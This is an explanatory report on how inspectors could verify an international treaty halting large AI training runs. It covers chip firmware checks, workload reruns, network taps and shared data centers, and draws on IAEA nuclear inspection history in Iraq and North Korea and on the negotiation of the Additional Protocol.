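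The chips could keep this record if inspectors could trust them to. Firmware can determine what a chip logs, so inspectors would want to know that every chip runs an approved version. Many chips already have secure boot, which checks for a digital signature at startup and refuses software without one. Inspectors could also compare hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, proposes keeping hashes of approved system software so that inspectors can later check a system against them.

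A successful check would show that the chips have the right software and settings to produce accurate logs. Baker and colleagues also imagine chips that sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model.

Inspectors can't infer what firmware ran earlier from the firmware they see, unless a counter or outside sensor shows that nobody swapped it in between. Corrupted firmware could also falsely report that it was intact. To rule that out, inspectors would have to trust the underlying hardware, which has a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use for this kind of protection. Engineers can fix some flaws with an update, but others remain until the hardware is replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

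Rival states also face the risk that the company that designed the chips is working with the government under inspection. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that nobody can verify the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Even destroying it may not reveal sabotage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design in a way that an electron microscope would almost certainly miss. He recommends that the field largely stop trying to build advanced processors that two rival states can both trust.

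Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access by inspectors can often substitute for chip security that isn't ready. For example, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since a reply from far away takes longer, but this fails if anyone has copied the chip's secret key. Inspectors can go and look at the chip instead. Physical access works well for finding chips but much less well for finding out how an operator uses them. For that, it is useful mainly because it lets inspectors install and guard equipment that monitors the chips' work.

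A thorough firmware review would require the chip designer to disclose confidential parts of its design. The AI developer could keep its weights and customer data private, but would still reveal how it arranges its clusters. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the software versions and settings which known weaknesses the operator had failed to fix, so a military site would have good reason to object.

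### Workload records and reruns

Workload records let inspectors test an operator's account of what its chips did. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which inspectors pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one, and repeat the training between them with the declared code and data. A result close to the later checkpoint supports that part of the record. For a model in use, inspectors would rerun a random sample of questions and compare the answers with the recorded ones.

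Inspectors can detect false records by checking a small random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they miss every false one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 1% of the records are false, 300 checks leave a 5% chance of missing them all. If hiding the run that took up 0.13% of a large site meant falsifying 0.13% of the records, about 2,300 checks would leave the same 5% chance. That is a small number for an automated system, and Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of workloads a day. He adds that a government that wants to stay in a treaty while cheating has to escape detection every time.

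This calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, but someone could design a false record to pass. Researchers have proposed defenses, such as making developers use training data in a verifiably random order, but testing has been limited. A rerun of an honest record can also differ slightly from the original because of how the hardware works, so inspectors must allow some mismatch. Baker and colleagues think operators can remove these differences with little overhead for inference, but would probably have to account for them statistically for training.

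Reruns also check only the work that an operator has declared. Inspectors would have to confirm separately that the declared jobs add up to everything the chips did, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At half their rated speed, the chips would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator declares 2 × 10²⁵ and explains that its code was inefficient and used only 39% of the rated speed. The difference would be enough for five training runs at the draft's upper limit, but the explanation may well be true, since jobs use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of the rated speed.

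Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chips would leave error margins like this. Their task is also easier than the draft's, because they aim to oversee work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's threshold for a ban. Their methods might catch a company building a leading model in secret, but Baker and colleagues do not claim the methods would catch everything the draft would forbid.

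Records, code and reruns could expose what an operator most wants to protect. Someone who copies the weights has the finished model without paying to train it. The code contains the methods that give a developer its lead. Customer records include private conversations and business plans, and at a military site they would show what officers were asking their AI to do. No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors read this material, so researchers have looked for ways to check the records without showing them to anyone.

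### Verification hardware and a shared data center

Harack and colleagues' preferred solution is to separate collecting the evidence from examining it. Operators would install verification hardware, simple devices outside the AI chips that each do one narrow job. For example, a network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, and a sensor measures power. Factories can make these devices with older, simpler technology than AI chips need, so both governments could examine the designs and oversee production. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious device, a secure processor housed with the AI chip that could keep logs and count FLOP across many chips.

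The governments would jointly build and guard a data center to examine the evidence, which Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data center. Equipment at the operator's site would first produce hashes of the code, models and data in use. The operator would later load the originals into the shared center, whose computers would confirm that they matched the hashes and then check them against the treaty's rules. Neither government would see the data, and only the result of the check would leave the building.

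Cankaya's design puts the examination in a sealed room at the operator's own site. He follows a single customer request through the system:

1. The request and the model's answer pass through a tap, which hashes them along with all the other traffic.
2. The hashes go to the inspectors and the operator at the same time. The operator recomputes them to make sure that the tap isn't sending anything else.
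3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Weeks later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must bring the matching data into the sealed room.
5. At least three separate sets of computers repeat the work: one that the operator trusts, one that the inspectors trust, and one that a third party trusts. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree.

An operator would gain nothing by deleting the data after a day, because the inspectors would already have the hashes, and failing to produce matching data would count as failing the check. This makes a delayed visit much less dangerous, as long as all traffic passes through the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a tap of this kind, in which processors from rival parties check each other's hashes.

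The design is weaker on training, which matters for a treaty that would halt training. When a model answers questions (inference), text flows in and out of a small group of chips. A training run can keep nearly all of its traffic inside the cluster, so Cankaya would have to place the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links within it. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on fast links could fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so it would have to record samples instead of all the traffic. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

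### How soon the tools could be ready

The published estimates range from immediately to several years:

| Tool | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Immediately, given physical access | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Verification devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues, 2025 |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
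| Verified rules for computing in data centers | Not today; within a few years if governments make a serious effort | Harack and colleagues, 2025 |
| New security features inside AI chips | Several years to become a meaningful share of all chips | Harack and colleagues, 2025 |

The gap between months and years is partly the time needed, after a device is built, to establish that it can be trusted against a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until substantial research has been done, including attempts by skilled attackers to break the checks. Little money was going into this work. They count $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a broader group. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the 2024 grants would have bought about 130 H100 chips.

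Work in 2026 has produced more detailed designs and some laboratory measurements, but no system that inspectors could take into a rival's data center and rely on. Cankaya's target is equipment that operators can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. He calls his paper a working draft and lists parts that still need building or testing, including a treaty-grade version of the device that strips hidden signals from network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. They consider the highest level, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

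AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues against waiting and proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but couldn't change anything. The companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes.

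Whole-lab inspection would expose nearly all of a company's secrets. The article argues that states can easily steal these secrets anyway, but this is only partly convincing, because a spy gets some of them and may be caught, while an inspector with these powers would get most of them legally. The logs would also come from the company's own systems. A government determined to cheat could order the company to falsify them, though it would have to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, although they expect automation to reduce the number of people such projects need. If governments wanted a halt next month, something like whole-lab inspection would probably be their only way to look closely at how companies use their chips.

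### What an operator could cover

Most governments would want managed access, in which the operator's staff could hide much of the data center without harming the inspection. They could turn off screens, cover whiteboards and remove customers' names from documents. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the monitoring devices on site, as IAEA inspectors do with theirs, while the operator's staff supervise. The operator could also open a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions.

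*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes an AI reviewer that would search a company's code and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, without showing the code to human inspectors. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewer.

For a visit to be useful, inspectors must be able to look into every space that could hold AI chips, including racks the operator describes as ordinary storage. If a room has to stay closed, they need at least to measure the power going in and see where the network cables lead. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a closed room that uses 50 kilowatts could hold about 70 of them. Those chips could pass 10²² FLOP in 40 hours and 10²⁴ in under six months. A power limit can make a closed room tolerable, but only a very small room would be harmless under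 the draft's limits.

The inspectors also have to choose which records to test, because an operator could pick only records it hasn't falsified. The operator may keep the contents private, but it has to bring the original data into the sealed room whenever inspectors ask, and it can't withhold a record because the customer is important.

Military computing is the hardest case. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors have no reason to go near that equipment. They also want research into data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor even after an army had moved them to a secret location. An army could reasonably refuse to show its prompts and its models' outputs. It would still have to disclose its number of chips and total computing, because it could use 10,000 H100s in a hall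 closed to inspectors to break the ban in 28 hours, however carefully they checked the rest of the country.

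## Iraq and North Korea, where ordinary nuclear inspections fell short

In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program, partly in buildings beside the ones that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year, and kept passing its inspections. An army could secretly use AI chips in a closed hall in roughly the same way. North Korea hid its work less well. Inspectors found within months that its figures were inconsistent and asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused.

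### What inspectors could reach before 1991

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks their nuclear material. The agreement covers all material in peaceful use, including any that the state has failed to declare. But *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains that the detailed procedures gave inspectors few ways to look for undeclared material. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points", places inside declared facilities that the agency and the state had agreed on beforehand, and had no right to enter neighbouring buildings.

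Inspectors also usually gave notice before visiting. The standard agreement required at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with the most dangerous material and a week for the rest, though it allowed some unannounced visits. A state could reject individual inspectors.

These rules suited an audit of declared material, and Rosenthal and colleagues report no significant diversion from declared stocks. Governments seem to have assumed that their intelligence services would find any secret plants and tell the agency where they were. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, some governments were tracking and intercepting equipment bound for Iraq's secret program, but they gave the agency no evidence of where it was going and may not have known themselves.

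The agency had one stronger tool, the special inspection. If it considered a state's information inadequate, it could request more information and access to more places. It needed the state's consent unless the Board of Governors, the group of governments that oversees the IAEA, decided that access was "essential and urgent". The state then had to comply without delay, and the Board could report a refusal to the UN Security Council. Officials came to see special inspections as a confrontational step that required a compelling case.

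### What Iraq hid

Iraq's main nuclear center was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Its declared facilities, chiefly two research reactors and a small fuel laboratory, occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Elsewhere on the site, in buildings inspectors had never entered, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium (concentrating the rare form needed for a bomb).

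Iraq put its larger plants at undeclared sites around the country. At Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, it was building plants to enrich uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute estimate that the two plants together would have produced about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. They put the cost of the whole program at more than $3 billion.

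Some of this secrecy was probably legal. A state did not have to describe a new plant to the agency until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm duty to mention several large plants still under construction. Iraq also produced over 100 tons of uranium concentrate that was too impure for the reporting rules to cover, and neither Iraq nor its suppliers had to report the specialized equipment it imported.

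At least one government already suspected Tarmiya before the war. Inspectors had no ordinary way to follow up such a tip with a visit, and Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have acted on it through a special inspection, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify one.

Dillon and Baute, who each led the IAEA's team in Iraq and so had an interest in defending the agency's staff, call the episode a failure of the safeguards system that the staff could not have prevented. Rosenthal and colleagues, writing from American nuclear laboratories, mostly agree but add that the agency didn't use all the powers it had. For example, it rarely used its power to recheck the design of operating plants. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that a system built around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones,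 in Iraq and elsewhere, although outsiders discovered the weapons programs, or states abandoned them, before they produced a bomb.

The ordinary inspections may still have protected the material they covered. Iraq had declared the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and it left this fuel alone until after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when it began a crash program to turn the fuel into a first bomb. Because inspectors came twice a year, a government willing to risk discovery could hope to work for several months before they found out.

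### The access that the Security Council imposed

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything it had for making nuclear weapons. It ordered immediate inspections and directed the IAEA to destroy, remove or disable what it found. The resolution also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the same for chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM could also name further sites for the IAEA to inspect.

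In August, Resolution 707 demanded a "full, final and complete" declaration and banned nearly all nuclear activity in Iraq, leaving only uses of isotopes such as those in medicine and farming. Resolution 715, in October, approved a plan for monitoring the country over the long term. Dillon and Baute describe the resulting rights of access as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede". The differences are large on all five details that determine the strength of an inspection power:

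| | Routine inspection before 1991 | Special inspection | Iraq from 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trigger it | The IAEA, within agreed limits | The IAEA, if information was inadequate | The IAEA; UNSCOM could add sites |
| Who could block it | The state, outside the agreed points | The state, unless the Board called access essential and urgent | Nobody, legally |
| Notice | Usually a day or a week | Talks with the state first | None required |
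| What inspectors could see | Agreed points in declared facilities, and records | The additional places and information requested | Any site, document or person |
| What could follow a refusal | A report to the Security Council | A report to the Security Council | Continued sanctions and the threat of force |

### Trucks, trunks and a parking lot

Iraq at first declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. In May 1991, the first inspection team found the declared reactor fuel, but where it had expected signs of a secret program it found only stripped and bombed buildings. According to Thorne, as soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large discs, which were the magnets.

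The second team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards turned it away. Iraq let the inspectors in three days later, after high-level protests, but the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work within days but still denied wanting a bomb.

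The inspectors succeeded in that chase because the evidence was physically so large. Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick. Computer logs would have been far easier to destroy.

Inspectors found the proof of Iraq's weapons program in documents. In September 1991, acting on intelligence from member states, they entered a building in central Baghdad and found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the trunks by force and returned them early the next morning with some documents missing. But inspectors had hidden a few papers in their clothes, and one of those papers identified the factory where Iraq planned to develop and make the weapons. At a second building, inspectors refused to hand over what they had found, and the Iraqis kept them in the parking lot from 24 to 28 September, in front of television cameras.

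The Council had expected the IAEA to carry out its destruction plan in 45 days, but the last of Iraq's bomb-usable fuel did not leave the country until February 1994, almost three years after the ceasefire. That August, the agency set up a continuous presence in Baghdad, which let it inspect any place at any time without notice. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, considers this far more effective than sending teams from headquarters.

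Iraq still had secrets in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run its weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, Iraqi officials pretended to discover a cache of documents at his chicken farm and led inspectors to it. They admitted to the crash program and revealed how far their bomb design had progressed. They also confirmed that a major enrichment project had operated on the outskirts of Baghdad. Inspectors had suspected this but had been unable to confirm it or rule it out in four years of almost unlimited legal access.

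By October 1997, the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make nuclear weapons. Iraq's own National Monitoring Directorate, in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), counted 573 nuclear site inspections, excluding those for long-term monitoring.

### The end of inspections and their return

UNSCOM's relations with Iraq were worse. In late 1997 and early 1998, Iraq resisted inspections of large compounds it called presidential sites. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad in February 1998 and agreed to special procedures for eight of them, under which senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors. This was a form of managed access, even though UNSCOM had the strongest inspection rights on record.

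The compromise broke down later that year when Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for almost four years.

Ordinary safeguards visits continued. In January 2002, a team went to Iraq, checked sealed stocks of uranium unsuitable for bombs, and reported good cooperation. Iraq had passed the same kind of inspection in the 1980s, but this time the agency openly acknowledged its limits. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said such visits could not replace the inspections the Council had ordered.

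Baute writes that while there were no inspectors on the ground, satellite pictures helped the agency prepare for future visits but could not show whether nuclear work was going on. Defectors told stories that nobody could check, and governments took worst-case guesses at face value. He thinks inspectors could easily have resolved many of these concerns.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which removed the special treatment of presidential sites. On 7 March 2003, after more than 200 nuclear inspections, ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program, though he wanted more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. A year later, Baute reported that nothing the American-led search teams had found contradicted the IAEA's assessment.

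Inspectors with these powers can therefore find a hidden program, dismantle it and later confirm that nobody has rebuilt it. But Iraq accepted the powers after losing a war, while under oil sanctions and the threat of further bombing. Foreign intelligence services also told inspectors where to look. Once the Council's members disagreed about how hard to press, Iraq could keep the inspectors out, although their legal rights hadn't changed.

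South Africa is a partial exception to the view that no state would voluntarily grant such access. After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it let the IAEA visit any location the agency considered necessary. Inspectors investigated a shaft in the Kalahari Desert that had been built for nuclear tests and covered by a concrete pad used for vehicle repairs. In 1993, South Africa disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart, and it let inspectors interview the program's former managers. It had already given up the weapons, which presumably made openness much easier than it would be for a government that still wanted its secret program.

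### North Korea and the two waste sites

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country reported that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel at its new plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. It also reported a 1970s experiment that had yielded a few grams. Inspectors sampled the plutonium from the 1990 run and the radioactive waste it had left. Their compositions should have matched if both came from the same batch of fuel, but they didn't, which suggested that North Korea had run the plant several times.

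IAEA head Hans Blix told the Security Council that North Korea's plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match", so there had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere. He added that the samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms (IAEA, 1993). A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, so it made sense to look for the waste.

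American satellite pictures drew attention to two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear center. One was a building that IAEA officials had visited in September 1992, when they saw a single story with some military equipment in it. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower story that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, North Korea had covered what looked like a waste store with earth, erased the road and planted trees.

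The agency first sought an informal visit, hoping North Korea would accept that more easily. On 9 February 1993, it formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using another country's intelligence. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix replied that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection and offered to discuss how to protect legitimate secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples.

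The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the Board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. The referral came 51 days after the formal request for access. In that time, about 230 H100s could complete a training run at the draft halt treaty's upper limit. The delay mattered less for nuclear inspection, because thousands of cubic meters of radioactive waste are hard to remove.

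The Council called on North Korea to comply but could not force it to. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, but kept the two sites closed, according to the antinuclear group WISE. In March 1994, it stopped inspectors from completing agreed checks even at a declared plant, according to a later IAEA report. A deal with the United States that year froze the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision but left the dispute over past plutonium for later. The deal broke down in 2002, North Korea disabled the agency's surveillance equipment, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

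The agency had carried out only one special inspection before this, in Romania, where a new government requested it to clear up what its predecessor had done. The power has existed since the early 1970s, but it appears to have led to only one inspection, by invitation, and one refusal. Iraq's case, more than North Korea's, pushed governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access without the confrontation of a special inspection.

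Samples from a declared plant had shown that North Korea's declaration was false. North Korea refused the requested inspection, but its refusal turned a technical dispute into an official finding of noncompliance, which it could not veto. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could block both the inspection and the finding.

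## How the Additional Protocol widened nuclear inspectors' access

In Iraq, IAEA inspectors had no right to enter the buildings next to the ones they checked. In a state with an Additional Protocol in force, inspectors can ask during a visit to see such a building and enter it two hours later. The protocol is an agreement that a state concludes with the IAEA on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. In *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, Mayhew (2023) calls it a voluntary legal instrument, meaning that no state has to sign one, but it binds any state that does.

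The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text on 15 May 1997, about six years after the discovery of Iraq's hidden program. The text gives inspectors a good deal less access than the agency's secretariat (its permanent staff) had first proposed.

### Which measures needed new legal authority

The quickest reforms needed no new agreement. In 1992, the Board changed what states must report about the design of their nuclear plants, and when. Rosenthal and colleagues consider this the most important early step. The secretariat presented a larger reform plan, Programme 93+2, in December 1993.

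That plan raised a legal question, because the ordinary agreements gave the IAEA a broad duty but narrow powers. In February 1995, the secretariat explained that the duty to look for undeclared material could be read generously, as implying the powers needed to find it, or strictly, as giving the agency only the powers the agreements spelled out. Spain leaned toward the generous reading and Egypt preferred the strict one. The secretariat advised caution, because each agreement had two parties and the agency could not reinterpret it alone. It also wanted something more stable than voluntary permission, which a state could withdraw.

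The agency therefore divided its plan in two. Under existing agreements, it would take environmental samples in places that inspectors could already enter, make more unannounced inspections and monitor some equipment remotely. It would need new authority to ask about research and factories that handled no nuclear material, and to enter places beyond the agreed points. Rosenthal and colleagues find that governments hardly debated how to divide the measures, since a new agreement let them avoid a long argument about the old ones. But because the new powers are in a separate protocol, the agency can hardly claim them in states that have not signed it.

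### What the secretariat asked for and what states cut

In June 1996, the Board set up a committee to negotiate the text. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that 61 states attended the main rounds of talks, which ended the following April.

The committee argued most about what reason inspectors would need for a visit. The secretariat's first draft required almost none. Japan, Egypt and Brazil wanted to allow visits only to resolve a question or an inconsistency in a state's reports, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, Sweden and others replied that inspectors also had to look for hidden work at sites with nuclear material, where Iraq had hidden some of its work. The United States added that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could look only at those sites. Under the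 committee's compromise, inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site without a specific doubt, but elsewhere they usually need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. The committee left out "significant" so that a state could not delay a visit by arguing that the inconsistency was too small.

Much of what the agency wanted to see belonged to private companies. Nuclear plants hold licenses and expect inspectors, but a firm that makes metal tubes may never have dealt with a nuclear regulator. Several governments also said that their constitutions limited searches of private property. Germany, Belgium and others tried to make states' duties subject to national laws or constitutions. The secretariat objected that a government could then pass a law that neutralized the protocol. Britain proposed that a state unable to give access to a location with no nuclear material make "every reasonable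 effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. Mexico found the phrase imprecise and feared loopholes, but the chairman insisted that it meant a very serious effort.

The secretariat wanted no notice requirement for a building on a site where inspectors were already working, while Egypt and Syria wanted 48 hours' notice for every visit. The secretariat had evidence from field trials, in which inspectors already at a site asked to see 35 places there and got into 34 of them within 15 minutes. The two hours' notice in the final text is therefore a political compromise, and it gives most operators far more time than they need to arrange access.

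Concern about business secrets shaped the lists of what states must report. The secretariat asked for each factory's output and capacity. Belgium said firms would be reluctant to reveal their output, and the final text requires only a description of the "scale of operations", a term nobody defined. The committee also removed beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which have both civilian and military uses. Australia argued that even a country building its first bomb could use tritium to make it more powerful, but Japan, Canada and France insisted on leaving it out, and the secretariat gave in. The agency had hoped to verify imports and exports of nuclear equipment, but under the final text exporters report their shipments and importers confirm them only if the agency asks.

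States without nuclear weapons also wanted to know what the five recognized nuclear powers would accept. Russia objected that inspecting the many plants in those five countries would be tremendously expensive. In the end, each of the five chose its own measures and announced them at the meeting that approved the protocol. The United States offered to accept the whole protocol except where it affected national security. France and Britain offered to accept parts of it, including some access for inspectors, while Russia and China offered information but no access. Rosenthal and colleagues believe the Board could not have agreed on the protocol without these offers. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI treaty, because the two countries it would most need to bind, the United States and China, were among the five that set their own terms.

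### What states declare

A state must submit a declaration within 180 days of its protocol taking effect and update most of it by 15 May each year. For each nuclear site, the state provides a map and describes every building, including its use and, if they aren't obvious, its contents. It also reports its uranium mines, its larger stocks of raw uranium, its plans for nuclear energy over the next ten years, and any factory that carries out one of 15 listed activities, such as assembling the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It reports exports of listed equipment every quarter.

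A state must describe all government-funded or government-controlled research on making, using or reprocessing nuclear fuel, even if the research involves no nuclear material. It must also make every reasonable effort to report private research, but only the most sensitive kinds, such as work on enrichment. Basic science is exempt.

Each state draws the boundaries of its own sites, so it could leave out buildings it does not want inspected. To limit this, the protocol's definition of a site includes nearby installations that provide essential services, and the agency can ask about places outside the boundary that seem to be connected with the site.

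### Where inspectors may go, and on what grounds

The protocol calls the new visits complementary access, and it avoids the word "inspection" for them. The grounds for a visit, the permitted activities and the state's room to refuse all depend on the place:

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | A selective check that nothing undeclared is there | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No alternative |
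| Uranium mines and other declared places with nuclear material outside routine checks | The same | The same, except for seals; also count and measure the material and read records about it | No alternative |
| Former nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | No alternative |
| Declared research sites and factories without nuclear material | A question or inconsistency | Look around, take samples, use radiation detectors, read relevant production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort by other means, without delay |
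| Any other place in the country | A question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at nearby places or by other means, without delay |

Inspectors give at least 24 hours' written notice, with their reasons and the activities they plan. If they are already visiting a site, they can give two hours' notice for a place on it, or less in exceptional circumstances. Japan gave "hot pursuit" as an example. The secretariat thought that sounded too dramatic and wanted the exception to also cover an inspector who simply sees something puzzling.

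Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors if they don't delay them. The agency also promises not to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Some governments thought it already audited nuclear material too mechanically and did not want it to treat factories and laboratories the same way.

### Environmental sampling

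An inspector who wipes a bench with a cloth can pick up particles too small to see, and a laboratory can often tell from them what kind of nuclear work someone did there. At an enrichment plant, for example, the particles can show that the operator enriched uranium beyond the declared level. The agency first collected baseline samples of what normal operations leave behind, to compare with later samples. By the end of June 1997, it had collected baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states.

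States wanted protection against laboratory errors, which could start an international crisis. Brazil proposed sending its own representative to follow the analysis of samples, but the secretariat doubted this was feasible. Algeria asked for three samples to be taken each time: one for the agency, one for the state and a third in case the first two disagreed. The secretariat replied that it already did this.

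The protocol extended sampling to any place in the country, on the grounds set out above. It also provides for collecting air, water, soil and vegetation over a wide area to look for hidden nuclear facilities. Mexico thought this method excessive, and China considered it unproven. European governments saw little use for it in Europe, where rivers cross several countries with nuclear facilities. The agency may not use the method until the Board approves it.

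Sampling can raise questions years after the work that left the traces. The IAEA identified processed uranium particles from three undeclared places in Iran, one in 2019 and two in 2020, and was still seeking explanations when it reported to its Board in 2023 (IAEA, 2023).

### Managed access under Article 7

A state can ask for managed access on any of these visits. Article 7 allows it for three reasons: to prevent the spread of information that could help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. Germany, for example, did not want foreign inspectors to study the design of its enrichment centrifuges.

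Some governments wanted to add "classified" information or "national security" to the model text. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label anything classified, and the committee left both terms out. The model text also has no exemption for military sites.

The state decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, but the limits it sets must not prevent inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that a location contains nothing undeclared. Greece wanted the text to say that the agency decides what is necessary. The chairman thought this redundant because everyone already understood it that way. A state that wanted to dispute the agency's decision might still point out that the text does not say this.

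States can tell the agency in advance which rooms may need managed access, and doing so helped avoid surprises in the field trials. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the negotiators left no guidance on how the state and the agency should agree on the arrangements when notice is as short as two hours.

Managed access limits what inspectors can see, and a separate article requires the agency to protect what they learn, with rules for its staff and procedures for handling leaks. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the agency had broken its earlier, simpler promise of confidentiality.

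### From a question to a visit

Suppose that a metalworks, in a country with one small research reactor, buys a large number of zirconium tubes from abroad. Such tubes usually hold reactor fuel, but zirconium also resists corrosion, so chemical plants use it too. The case might go like this:

1. The exporting country lists the tubes in its quarterly report, with the quantity and the place where the buyer will use them. If they left in early January, the report is due by the end of May.
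2. The agency asks the importing country to confirm the shipment. The country has 60 days to answer.
3. The country confirms it and says that the tubes are for a chemical plant. The agency thinks there are too many for that and asks for an explanation. It has to do this before requesting a visit, unless it believes that the delay would defeat the purpose.
4. The explanation doesn't convince the agency, so it gives 24 hours' written notice of a visit to the metalworks.
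5. The country asks for managed access because the company has a secret welding process. The company covers the welding machine's controls, but inspectors must still be able to examine every space where someone could be making fuel.
6. The inspectors look around, wipe surfaces, use their radiation detectors and check the shipping records.
7. The agency tells the country what its inspectors did within 60 days of the visit, and what they found within 30 days of establishing the results.

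If the owner refused to open the gate and the government had no legal power to make him, the government would have to offer inspectors an alternative at once. It might bring the tubes to a government laboratory or let inspectors take samples along the fence. If the metalworks were on the reactor's site, inspectors could go in without first raising a question, and the government could not offer a substitute for access.

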